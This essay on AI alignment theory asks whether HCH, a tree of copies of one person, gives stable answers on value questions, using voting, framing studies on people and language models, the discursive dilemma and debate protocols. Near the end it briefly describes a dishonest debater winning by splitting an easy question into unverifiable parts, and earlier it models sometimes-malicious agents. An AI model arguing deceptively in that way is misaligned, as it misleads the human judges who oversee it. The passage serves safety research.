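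*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows that voting can prevent errors throughout a very long task when its conditions hold. The researchers had a small OpenAI language model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. Each call to the model proposed one move, and the system accepted a move once it was three votes ahead of every other candidate. The system finished without an error, whereas the researchers note that one with a 1% error rate per step would be expected to fail after about a hundred steps.

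But errors clustered even here. The first two votes were both wrong on more moves than they would have been if errors were independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers reduced the clustering by discarding replies that were too long or badly formatted, since these tended to come from confused reasoning. They had also put the strategy in the prompt, and every position had a known correct move. Meyerson and colleagues therefore tested whether voting can keep errors out of a long procedure, not whether it improves judgment.

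On a question of value, it may be impossible to tell a shared bias from a shared conviction. If 90% of the copies favour the sister, the cause could be love or guilt about having neglected her, and the votes would be the same. An outside observer might call the guilt a distortion, but if HCH defines Hugh's values, no separate fact about his values could support that judgement.

### Christiano's remedy

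Building a strong agent out of many weak ones makes failure more likely, since one bad agent may make the whole system fail. In October 2016 Christiano proposed a countermeasure, reliability amplification. It starts from agents that usually behave well but have a small probability ε of being malicious, and tries to construct an agent of similar ability that is malicious much less often.

The procedure samples three agents, lets them talk and has each propose an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If ε is 1%, two or more of the three agents are bad only 0.03% of the time, and in those cases the procedure fails. Exactly one is bad about 3% of the time. Picking at random would then choose the bad proposal a third of the time, leaving the overall failure rate at about 1%. Any improvement therefore has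 to come from the two good agents recognising good proposals. If they can halve the bad agent's chance of winning, the failure rate drops to about 0.5%, and repeating the procedure can lower it further.

Voting has to remove errors faster than the tree adds them. Suppose a Hugh asks ten sub-questions and one bad reply ruins his answer, so that the failure rate rises from ε to about 10ε. In the best case, a vote of three reduces this to about 3(10ε)² = 300ε², which is smaller than ε only if ε is below 1/300. A failure rate of 0.1% rises to 1%, and the vote lowers it to 0.03%. A failure rate of 1% rises to 9.6%, and the vote lowers it only to 2.6%, which grows to about 86% after two more rounds.

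Von Neumann had found a similar threshold for machines whose voting parts are themselves faulty. If each part fails independently with probability ε, a vote of three turns an error rate η into

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

When ε is below 1/6, repeated voting brings an error rate that starts under one half to a low level. If parts fail 8% of the time, for example, it settles at just over 10%. When ε is 1/6 or more, repeated voting moves any starting error rate toward one half. The 1/6 limit applies to the most favourable wiring. His construction for arbitrary networks needed ε below 0.73% and roughly tripled the number of parts for each extra step of depth, which made it impractical. A thought experiment can use as many Hughs as it needs, but it still matters how reliably each Hugh combines the replies. He can surely count matching replies, but deciding whether two long answers amount to the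 same recommendation is harder.

Christiano pointed out other differences from computing. Uncorrupted runs of a computation agree on one correct result, whereas a deliberation may have many acceptable ones. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, all equally likely, and copies with different good answers can't agree, no vote will get the error rate below 1%. So the copies have to negotiate a consensus. On a task with several steps, they also need to agree on a plan that the others can continue if one fails. All this takes time they could have spent thinking. The agents must also have roughly equal abilities, which they do in HCH because they are all Hugh, and their failures must be independent. Christiano treated questions on which an otherwise good agent fails as a separate problem, "security amplification".

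The remedy looks good when one copy of Hugh slips, for example by forgetting that the marsh is for sale, because he would correct himself as soon as another copy mentioned it. It's less clear what the remedy should do when the copies disagree and none of them has made a mistake. A Hugh who favours the reserve isn't malicious, and two Hughs who favour the sister have no special right to treat him as faulty.

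### How often people reverse themselves

Psychologists can't restart a person from the same state, but they have asked people the same moral questions more than once. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated whether the person should do it on a seven-point scale, then did so again six to eight days later, with only the characters' names changed. On average, 14% of the ratings crossed the midpoint between "should" and "should not". The figure ranged from 8% to 20% across dilemmas, and just over half of the participants switched sides at least once. In a third round, with 241 of the same people, the average was 12%.

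Few of these reversals looked like considered changes of mind. People who had reversed a judgment between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing again between the second and third. Only about 19% of the reversals came from participants who said that thought or discussion had changed their minds.

A reversal rate of 14% is compatible with very different splits within individuals. If everyone gives their usual answer with the same probability p, and the two occasions are independent, the rate is 2p(1 − p), so p is about 92%. Taking the majority of three answers would raise that to 98%. But the rate would also be 14% if 72% of people always gave the same answer and the other 28% chose between the two answers at random with equal odds. For that 28%, the majority of three answers would be as random as a single answer. The repeat reversals suggest that the second case is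 at least partly right.

Asking more than three times helps to separate the two. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had people choose which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices were repeated across sessions, with only the order of presentation changed. In the larger of the two studies, which analyzed responses from 52 people, participants gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on the easy cases and 86% to 88% of the time on the controversial ones. On the controversial cases, some individuals always gave the same answer and others split evenly between the two patients. Only five of the 52 never changed their answer on any of the six choices.

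People took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. Boerstler and colleagues used all of each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to factors such as years of life gained or time on the waiting list. Answers were least stable when the two patients came out nearly equal under those weights.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up with 404 people, found that participants changed their answers to repeated cases 6% to 20% of the time. The researchers also fitted a decision rule to each person's choices in each session, and split people at the median on how stable their answers and their rules were. For 55 people, the answers were relatively unstable but the rule stayed much the same, which looks like noise around a settled view. For another 153, both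 were unstable. They couldn't tell from the choices alone whether a person's rule shifted because of fatigue or because the person had come to understand better what they cared about. Voting among copies may help with noise, but it can't determine whether an earlier view or a later one is the person's own.

These rates don't carry over directly to HCH. Participants in the kidney studies typically spent around ten seconds on a choice about strangers, whereas Hugh may have days to think about his sister. Their moods and recent experiences also differed between sessions, while every Hugh starts in the same condition, so some of the variation the researchers measured came from starting conditions and would not appear between nodes. But more time doesn't make two good uses of the money less evenly matched. Nearly every Hugh would probably agree that his sister should get some care, with or without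 a vote. If he is torn over the last $50,000, ten levels of voting would usually turn a leaning too slight for him to notice into a firm answer.

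## Does the wording of the question change the answer?

A leaning that slight could come from how the question is worded. "How much should my sister get?" and "How much should the reserve get?" are both about dividing the same $600,000, but HCH may answer them differently. HCH's framing sensitivity is how much its answer distribution changes when someone rewords the same question.

### Measuring the effect of wording

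Suppose HCH chooses among three wills, with these probabilities:

| Left to the reserve | "How much should my sister get?" | "How much should the reserve get?" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 20% |
| $100,000 | 30% | 30% |
| $150,000 | 20% | 50% |

We can measure framing sensitivity by adding up the absolute differences between the two probabilities for each will and halving the total. Here that gives (30 + 0 + 30)/2, or 30 percentage points. This is the most that rewording can change the probability of any statement about the answer, such as "the reserve gets nothing". The scale runs from 0, when the wording makes no difference, to 100, when the two wordings never produce the same will.

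The measure doesn't reflect how far apart the wills are. In the table, asking about the reserve raises the reserve's average share from $60,000 to $105,000. If rewording had moved the same 30% of runs from $100,000 to $150,000, framing sensitivity would still be 30 points, but the average would have risen by only $15,000.

Comparing the full distribution of answers under each wording separates the effect of wording from chance. If HCH answers "yes" 60% of the time under both wordings, its framing sensitivity is zero, yet any two runs will disagree 48% of the time. Anyone who counts how often rewording changes the answer therefore also needs to know how often the answer changes between runs with the same wording.

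### Rewordings and different questions

Some questions sound alike but mean different things, so Hugh's answers to them differ. Asked "What do I want?", he might say that he wants to leave everything to his sister, because it would ease his guilt. Asked "What should I want?", he might say that he should want to save the marsh too. Asked "What would I approve of?", he could name both wills, since people often approve of more than one option.

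A reasonable test is to show Hugh two questions side by side and ask whether they could have different right answers, but he won't always be sure. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1941 survey in which 62% of respondents said the United States should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. Most people would probably call these the same policy, but someone could insist that a government can decline to allow something without forbidding it.

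Other wordings carry information. Americans are consistently more willing to spend public money on "assistance for the poor" than on "welfare", but evidence suggests they think the two labels describe different programmes. In *The Generalizability of Online Experiments Conducted During The COVID-19 Pandemic*, Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022) twice asked the same people both questions, and the gap was about as large as when separate groups each answered one. If people had thought the questions were equivalent, some would presumably have made their answers match.

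Hugh has good reason to read messages closely, because they are the only information a node receives. If a copy asks him "What is the least the reserve could manage with?", he can infer that money is tight, and he should answer accordingly. It is therefore reasonable to require that HCH give the same answer to wordings Hugh himself would call equivalent, but not that it ignore wording altogether.

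### How far wording moves people

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known experiment on framing in 1981. Students chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that Programme A would save 200 people, while Programme B had a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. Another group read that 400 people would die under A, while B had a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 would. A was chosen by 72% of students in the "saved" version and 22% in the "die" version.

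Each student saw only one version, so the 50-point gap is a difference between two groups of students. Let pᵢ and qᵢ be the chances that person i picks A under the two wordings. The average of |pᵢ − qᵢ| can't be smaller than the gap between the two group averages, so, sampling error aside, the students' average framing sensitivity was at least 50 points. But a gap of zero wouldn't show that individuals were unaffected, because the wording could have pushed some people toward A and others away from it.

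Later studies mostly found a smaller effect. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 6,344 participants in 36 samples, and *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports that the effect was between 53% and 67% of its original size. Peyton and colleagues ran the experiment five times during the pandemic and found an average gap of 15 points, compared with 29 in five earlier experiments. Gaines asked 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020 to imagine setting their own state's pandemic policy and found a gap of about 5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Most other pandemic replications found an effect at least as large as Klein and colleagues did, so Gaines's result looks like the exception.

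There is little evidence that having days to think and caring about the outcome would protect Hugh from framing effects. The gap in Gaines's survey was about 20 points among people who had lost a friend, relative or co-worker to the disease, and 6 points among those who hadn't, though the bereaved group was too small for this to be conclusive. Kahneman also recalled that Tversky had found the effect among public-health officials.

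Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether expertise protects people from order and framing effects. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they found that the order in which professional philosophers read moral scenarios affected their verdicts about as much as it did other people's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they used trolley problems and a version of the disease problem. They made some participants wait before answering, and encouraged them to consider variants of the scenario and other ways of describing it. This didn't reduce the effects, and neither did familiarity with the problems or a stable prior opinion. These participants had only a short pause in a questionnaire, while Hugh would have several days and a machine full of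 helpers. Still, this is the closest anyone has come to testing whether a careful Hugh would overcome the influence of a framing, and the result is discouraging.

Wording seems to affect people less when they have a separate reason to choose. When Peyton and colleagues called the options "Program A" and "Program B", the wording moved Democrats by 15 points and Republicans by 20. When they labelled the certain option as the opposing party's programme, the shifts fell to 5 and 6 points, neither clearly different from zero. If Hugh long ago promised his sister lifelong care, the wording of the question will probably not affect that part of the estate.

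Order can matter within a single message too. In 1950 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley reported that 36% of Americans would let communist journalists report freely from the United States. When interviewers first asked whether American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union, the figure was 73%. People apparently felt bound to grant the other side a right they had just claimed for their own. Peyton and colleagues later found a similar difference of 25.5 points, close to the 30-point average of the earlier studies. If someone asks Hugh about his duties to his sister and to the reserve in one message, he may likewise carry over a principle from whichever duty comes first.

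### Language models in Hugh's place

Nobody can copy Hugh, so any real approximation would use a language model to predict what he would write. The answer would then depend partly on how the model itself responds to wording.

A model can give the same answer every time it sees the same prompt, yet that answer can depend almost entirely on the exact wording. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested four small models on a 40-item values questionnaire and 1,613 two-option decisions. They put each question to each model ten times, then repeated this with paraphrases, spelling errors and rearranged options. Mistral-7B never changed a questionnaire answer across the ten identical prompts. After minor changes to the prompt, it kept its original answer only about 21% of the time, compared with 17% for random picks from the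 six-point scale. The models were generally steadier on the two-option decisions, except for Llama-3-8B, which tended to pick whichever option came second.

Larger models give more consistent answers when the wording changes. Jared Moore and colleagues asked several models 8,000 questions on 300 topics. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024) reports that the largest models were fairly consistent across paraphrases and translations, sometimes more so than people. They were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on mild ones such as Thanksgiving.

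The kind of rewording also matters. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Surface edits, such as adding an irrelevant sentence, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. That is hardly more than noise, since the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 13% of the unedited dilemmas. Retelling the story from a different point of view, without the forum's slang, flipped 24.3%. The task instructions mattered even more. Only 35.7% of verdicts matched across three set-ups that differed in, for example, whether the models had to give the explanation before the verdict. For Hugh, the comparable change in point of view would be from "What should I leave my sister?" to "What should this man leave his sister?" He might well judge himself and a stranger differently,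 and it isn't obvious that he would be wrong to do so.

Some of these sensitivities appear in models but not in people. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared four models with 285 people on realistic dilemmas. The models tended to answer "no" even when rewording had reversed what "no" meant, but the people showed no such bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, also found a bias towards "no" in models. Replacing the neutral labels A and B with "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the bias was absent in two versions of Llama 3.1, one without chatbot training and one, called Centaur, trained on data from psychology experiments.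 A model trained to predict Hugh may therefore be a better stand-in than a chatbot told to imitate him.

The most thorough study is by Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, who ran 1.35 million trials on ten recent models and twenty dilemmas. Huang first had each model rate both courses of action on numerical scales, which gave its stance θ on each dilemma without any yes-or-no question. The probability of choosing a given course under two opposite wordings is then roughly

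p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), m is how hard the wording pushes, and s is how gradually the choice changes as the stance does. With two options, framing sensitivity is just the gap between p₊ and p₋.

The formula also applies to Hugh. Let θ be how strongly he favours giving the last $50,000 to the reserve, and suppose m = 0.3 and s = 0.2. If he barely favours it, with θ = 0.1, he chooses the reserve 88% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other. If he strongly favours it, with θ = 1, the figures are 99.8% and 97%. The wording has the same strength in both cases, but it changes his answer much only when he is nearly torn. If Hugh were more decisive, with s = 0.02, he would give nearly the same answer under both wordings at θ = 0.4, but the wording would almost entirely determine his answer at θ = 0.1. Voting among copies has much the same effect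 as a smaller s, because it amplifies small leanings.

Huang also had the models state their decisions in their own words and used other models to record which course each had chosen. The models committed to a course in 97.5% of cases, and their decisions agreed closely with the numerical ratings. This is mildly good news for HCH, in which Hugh writes free text. But free text removes only distortions that come from the form of the answer. The wording of the dilemmas stayed the same throughout, so Huang's results don't show how the models would have responded to "saved" in place of "die".

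None of this measures how sensitive a tree of human Hughs is to framing. If a chatbot says "no" too often, it is predicting Hugh wrongly, which doesn't show what the real Hugh would write. A model that ignored every rewording might also be wrong, because Hugh himself might be affected by wording. The human experiments are more relevant, but they tested people answering alone. In a tree, wording can affect the answer at many more points, since every Hugh words the questions he sends down, but he can also use the tree to try to counteract those effects.

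### Asking how to ask

Hugh could first ask a copy, "What is the best way to put this question?", and then send the recommended wording to another copy who never sees the original. But his question to the first copy also has a wording. He could ask how best to word that, and so on without end.

The regress may not be a serious problem, because the effect of wording can shrink at each level. Suppose that any two versions of the question about wording produce distributions of recommended wordings that are at most 40 points apart, and that no two recommended wordings have a framing sensitivity above 30 points. We can then pair the runs so that at least 60% of pairs use the same recommended wording and so have the same answer distribution. The remaining pairs can differ by at most 30 points, so the final answers are at most 0.4 × 30 = 12 points apart. If the 40-point limit also holds one level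 further up, the difference there is at most 4.8 points. If it continues to hold, the starting wording hardly matters after a few more levels.

The argument fails if Hugh's recommendations depend entirely on how someone asks for them. Hugh might always recommend a wording that names both the sister and the reserve when asked "What is the fairest way to put this?", and one that names only the sister when asked "What is the most natural way to put this?" The 40% then becomes 100%, and extra levels don't reduce it. Hugh could fairly object that these are different questions, but then someone has to choose between them.

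Even when the differences shrink, the wordings converge on the one Hugh habitually prefers. If he always puts family first, he ends up with a question that opens with his sister, however it was first worded. HCH is then robust, but the habit that fixes the wording might be the sort of accident that robustness was supposed to remove.

### Polling many wordings

Hugh could ask the question in a hundred wordings instead of looking for the best one, and combine the replies, but the result would still depend on which wordings he chose. Suppose 70% of copies give the reserve something when the question opens with the reserve, and 40% do when it opens with the sister. With fifty wordings of each kind, the overall figure is 55%. With ten that open with the reserve and ninety that open with the sister, it is 43%, which changes the result of a majority vote among many copies.

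There is no neutral list of wordings. If the list includes every text that Hugh would accept as equivalent, long-winded texts will vastly outnumber short ones, because each additional sentence multiplies the possibilities. A poll that weighted them all equally would mostly measure how Hugh answers rambling questions. If he writes the list himself, he'll probably start from the wording he has just read and stay close to it.

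He could at least balance the list, so that every wording that opens with the sister has a partner that opens with the reserve. This cancels the biases he knows about, but Huang's results suggest that others may remain. GPT-5.6-Luna looked nearly unbiased on balanced yes-or-no pairs, with a score of −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1, among the best of the ten models. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the same model showed a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, the largest in the study.

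### Looking for coherence

Perhaps Hugh should see the conflicting wordings together and work out an answer he can accept under all of them. One advantage over a vote is that he would have to think about the conflict.

Gaines's survey included a third version of the problem that described both the deaths and the lives saved. Respondents chose the certain option more often under this version than under either the "saved" or the "die" version, so the combined description had its own effect rather than an average of the other two. These respondents hadn't seen the separate versions, so they had no chance to notice that they conflicted. Tversky's health officials did have that chance, and Kahneman recalled that they responded with "embarrassed silence". A person can realise that two of their answers conflict without knowing which one to give up.

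The survey about journalists raises a harder problem, because people did make their answers consistent. Someone who thinks first about American reporters can settle on press freedom for everyone, while someone who thinks first about communist reporters can settle on national security and accept that other countries will keep Americans out too. Both positions are coherent, and the same person might have reached either. Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI alignment, has used this survey to argue that many people's values are underdetermined. He thinks it is a mistake to ask which position such a person "really" held, because there are several acceptable ways to resolve the matter and choosing among them requires a value judgment.

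Armstrong's *One-step hypothetical preferences* offers an explanation of why wording can change the answer. A person has few of his preferences in mind at any moment. A question brings some of them up by getting him to imagine the situation in a particular way, and a different phrasing can make him imagine it differently. For example, "What will my sister's care cost?" may make him think of his budget, while "Who will look after her?" may make him think of their childhood. According to Armstrong, the way a person's answers change with the phrasing is information about that person, and the resulting contradictions aren't random. When asked whether such questions uncover hidden preferences or force people to make something up, he said they do a bit of both.

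A reader of Armstrong's *Values determined by "stopping" properties* proposed looking for coherence among all the possible ways of asking, after first consulting people about how to consult them. The reader granted that this first step might be open to manipulation, but said it would be harder to manipulate than a single question. Armstrong replied that human values are contradictory, especially values about how to settle such contradictions. The reader answered that people couldn't have this argument unless they agreed, at some level, on its rules.

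Both have a point. Hugh surely accepts some rules, for example that it shouldn't matter whose name comes first. Such rules show that an answer is wrong if it changes with the order of the names, but not what should replace it. In his essay, Armstrong also warns that a process can end up very far from its starting point if it stops as soon as it meets a condition that takes no account of that starting point. "Keep revising until all wordings agree" is such a condition. Hugh could meet it by adopting the rule that family always gets everything, which gives the same will however anyone asks, but which he might reject today. Armstrong suggests penalising a process for straying too far from the person's present values, though he admits that those values aren't properly defined either.

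An experiment shows how a language model can be coherent without having good judgment. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes training a model on moral arguments that the model wrote and scored itself. Its advice became much more direct, and the share of hedged answers fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. But it accepted the user's framing slightly more often, up from 5.2% to 7.5% of cases. When given each side of a quarrel separately, it still agreed with whoever was telling the story about 44% of the time, almost the same rate as before training.

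Coherence might still define part of what Hugh values. In the table of wills, his sister always gets at least $450,000 under both wordings. If the same is true of every other wording he accepts as equivalent, then that much of the will doesn't depend on the wording, and it seems fair to call it his view. Armstrong's argument applies to the remaining $150,000, where the two wordings give different results and Hugh may have no settled view for a better question to uncover.

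## Does the way the question is broken up change the answer?

Suppose the wording is fixed, and the top Hugh reads "Should my sister get most of the estate?" He thinks she should if and only if she will need the money (A) and such a need would outweigh the reserve's claim (B). He could ask his copies about A and B separately and combine their answers, or he could ask each copy the whole question. Both methods seem reasonable, but they can lead to opposite wills.

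### The same opinions, opposite answers

Say three copies hold these opinions:

| | A: she will need the money | B: her need would outweigh the reserve | Most of the estate to her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Copy 2 | yes | no | no |
| Copy 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If Hugh has the copies vote on A and B separately, both pass, so he leaves his sister most of the estate. He doesn't if they vote on the whole question, even though no copy has changed his mind or contradicted himself.

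This is the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) also gives a more extreme example. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment, and each rejects a different one of the three conditions for doing so. Every condition has majority support, yet all three employees oppose the sacrifice. HCH could likewise return a will that every copy of Hugh would refuse to write if asked the whole question.

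Copies of one man differ only by chance, so we can read the table as giving each copy a one-third probability of holding each set of opinions. If one copy answers A and another answers B, both say "yes" 44% of the time (2/3 × 2/3). A single copy who gets the whole question says "yes" 33% of the time. But if 101 copies vote on each question, the final answer is "yes" over 99.9% of the time when the tree splits the question and less than 0.1% of the time when it doesn't.

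The more conditions there are, the less the copies need to disagree for this to happen. Suppose the will depends on ten conditions, and 90% of copies accept each one, independently of the others. Every condition easily passes a vote, but only 35% of copies accept all ten.

### Why a different voting rule won't fix it

List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. They consider rules that turn individual judgments into collective ones and meet three conditions:

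- **Universal domain:** the rule works for any combination of opinions, as long as each person's own opinions are rational.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who holds which opinion.
- **Systematicity:** the rule treats all propositions alike, so two propositions with the same supporters get the same verdict.

No such rule can guarantee collective judgments that are complete (for each proposition, they include it or its negation), consistent and deductively closed (they include whatever follows from them).

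The table shows why. A, B and "not both A and B" each have two supporters out of three, so the rule must accept all of them or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "both A and B", and therefore A, which is also a contradiction. For a larger odd number of copies, we can add pairs in which one copy accepts both A and B and the other rejects both, since each pair gives all three propositions one more supporter. For an even number, if half accept "both A and B" and half reject it, the proposition and its negation have equal support, so the rule can't choose between them.

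One of the conditions has to be dropped, and anonymity is a poor candidate because all the copies are the same man. Completeness is another option. With three propositions, requiring more than two-thirds support for each would prevent contradictions. But nothing in the table has that much support, so Hugh would get no verdict and would still have to write a will.

Relaxing universal domain is more promising. The dilemma can't arise for an odd number of copies if they can be ordered in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The majority opinions are then those of the middle copy. Such an ordering could exist if the copies differ only in, say, how worried they feel about money. There is no such ordering in the table, where copy 2 and copy 3 disagree with copy 1 about different things.

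A decomposition gives up systematicity, because the votes on the sub-questions count and nobody votes on the main question. But List and Pettit point out that there is "no independent mark of priority" to show which propositions should come first. Hugh could be surer that the marsh needs saving than of A or B, and conclude that his sister's need can't outweigh the marsh's.

When the sub-questions have true answers, there is a good case for voting on them first. Suppose each copy has a two-thirds chance of being right about A and, independently, the same chance of being right about B. Large votes on A and B will almost certainly get both right. But if both are true, only 44% of copies accept both, so a large vote on the whole question will almost certainly get it wrong. A has a true answer, since the sister either will or won't need the money, but if HCH defines Hugh's values, B has no true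 answer independent of HCH.

### Settling things in order

Splitting a question also puts its parts in an order, because Hugh sees each reply before he chooses his next sub-question. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002, published 2004) models someone who settles propositions one at a time. If the propositions already accepted imply an answer to the next one, the person accepts that answer, whatever their inclination. Otherwise, they follow their inclination.

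The estate gives a simple example. Hugh is inclined to agree that his sister's care needs full funding ($450,000) and that someone must buy the marsh ($200,000), but he has only $600,000. If he settles her care first, there isn't enough left for the marsh. If he settles the marsh first, her care falls $50,000 short. In both cases he reasons validly from the same inclinations.

List proved that two orders can lead to opposite verdicts on a proposition if and only if one consistent set of the person's inclinations implies it and another consistent set implies its negation. Order can still matter when all his inclinations could be true together. If he has no inclination about something they imply, one order may settle that point while another leaves it open.

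A Hugh whose views were fully consistent and deductively closed would therefore be immune, but a group of such Hughs would not be. List describes three ministers who all oppose a tax rise. Each wants more spending on a different two of education, health and defence, so an increase for each area has a majority. They agree that paying for all three increases would require higher taxes. If they vote on taxes first, they rule out a rise and have to turn down one of the increases. If they vote on spending first, they commit themselves to a tax rise that none of them wants. The same problem affects any rule that counts votes on every proposition in the same way, ignores who cast them and must always settle every proposition. For some combination of perfectly rational individual views, the outcome will depend on the order of the votes.

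*Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) applies the same model to the effects of wording. On their account, a person can consider background propositions in a different order when a problem is presented differently, and so reach the opposite decision. If that is right, asking "How much should my sister get?" may change the will partly by changing what Hugh asks first.

### Comparing wills two at a time

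Hugh could avoid premises altogether and just compare possible wills. Suppose the options are to leave the reserve nothing, $100,000 or $150,000, and three copies rank them as follows:

- Copy 1 puts his sister first and prefers nothing to $100,000, and $100,000 to $150,000.
- Copy 2 wants to give the reserve something without being extravagant. He likes $100,000 best, then $150,000, then nothing.
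- Copy 3 thinks $150,000 would attract another donor and save the marsh, while $100,000 would be wasted. He likes $150,000 best, then nothing, then $100,000.

By two votes to one, leaving nothing beats leaving $100,000, leaving $100,000 beats leaving $150,000, and leaving $150,000 beats leaving nothing. If Hugh compares two wills and then compares the winner with the remaining one, the will he leaves until last always wins. With many copies split equally among these rankings, each comparison is nearly certain to come out the same way each time, so HCH is almost perfectly repeatable, but the will it chooses still depends on the order of the comparisons.

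Condorcet described cycles like this in the eighteenth century. List and Pettit (2004) later compared their theorem about judgments with two established results about combining preferences.

A cycle can arise even when the copies agree. Suppose every Hugh judges the wills by the same three criteria, which rank them as the three copies do above, and prefers whichever will does better on two of the three. Exact copies would then agree on every comparison, but their shared preferences would still form a cycle. Two comparisons are enough to produce a winner, so a Hugh who is careful with his budget may never make the third, which would reveal the cycle.

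### Is the decomposition Hugh's own choice?

Hugh decides for himself how to break up the question. One could say that this choice is part of the judgment HCH is supposed to capture, and that splitting the question differently would mean making a different judgment.

This reply is partly right. A man who starts with what he owes his sister, and only then considers what the money could achieve, gives duty some priority, and that is surely a fact about his values. The reply also keeps HCH determinate, because the same settings fix both what Hugh writes and what he asks.

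But the choice may reflect very little of his values. Hugh picks his first sub-question before he has any replies, when he knows least about the problem. He may begin with care fees because they are easy to look up. He also chooses only the first split. Copies of him lower down choose the others without seeing the rest of the tree, so neither Hugh nor any copy approves the decomposition as a whole.

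One test is to show Hugh the results of both trees and ask whether he stands by his choice. He might say he can't weigh everything at once and trusts his opinions on A and B more than his opinion on the whole. The decomposition then reflects a view about how to think, and it seems fair to count it as his. If he says he could just as easily have used the other tree, the choice was an accident. Suppose he was equally likely to use either of the trees with 101 votes per question. HCH would then answer "yes" about half the time, even though each tree gives a nearly certain answer.

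### Trying several decompositions

Comparing decompositions works well for facts. Hugh can estimate the cost of his sister's care from annual fees and her life expectancy, or from what families in a similar position spent. If two methods each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, they are right 94% of the time when they agree. If both rely on the same guess about how long his sister will live, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

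For questions of value, agreement between decompositions is evidence that an answer is robust, as with different wordings. But checking for agreement by trying three decompositions at every node of a ten-level tree multiplies the number of nodes at the bottom by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

Research on debate suggests a method that takes less work. In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. Barnes explained to Filan that a debate follows a single path down the same kind of tree as HCH. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) argues that, if the debaters are good at predicting which arguments will win, one debate is evidence that other paths wouldn't have changed the result. Hugh could similarly ask a copy to look for the decomposition most likely to overturn his answer. If a determined search found none, that would be better evidence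 that his answer doesn't depend on the decomposition than agreement among the first three he thought of.

If the search succeeds, Hugh may have found a mistake he can correct, such as a tree that left out the price of the marsh. The discursive dilemma contains no such mistake. Hugh can look at the whole table, but he still has to give up A, B or his opposition to leaving his sister most of the estate. The table doesn't determine which, so he has to make a new judgment.

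That would be enough for robustness if he resolved the conflict the same way whichever tree he saw first. But if he gives priority to what he has already settled, as in List's model, he will favor the first tree's answer. Voting among decompositions has the same weakness as polling many wordings, because the result depends on which ones are included.

### Arguments that survive small doubts

Work on debate also provides a way to measure how fragile a decomposition is. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop a debater from winning by breaking an easy question into hard ones. For example, a quick test can show that a large number isn't prime. A dishonest debater can still argue that it is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these claims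 is false, but both debaters may be unable to find out which.

In their protocol, a prover called Alice splits a claim into sub-claims, and an estimator called Bob gives probabilities for the answers. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that sub-claim until they reach something a human can judge. Bob only has to express reasonable uncertainty about where the flaw might be, without finding it.

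Bob can undermine an honest Alice's argument, if it is delicate, by doubting each part slightly, so her argument has to be stable. The definition of stability starts with the correct answers to the sub-claims and lets each become wrong with probability at most ε, with the errors linked in any way. The decomposition is ρ-stable at that point in the tree if, for every ε, the combined verdict changes with probability at most ρε.

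If a claim requires ten sub-claims to be true, ρ is 10. Each sub-claim could fail only 10% of the time, but if exactly one failed on every occasion, the claim would always fail. If the claim is instead that most studies of a drug show that it works, and two-thirds of them do, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. In that case ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

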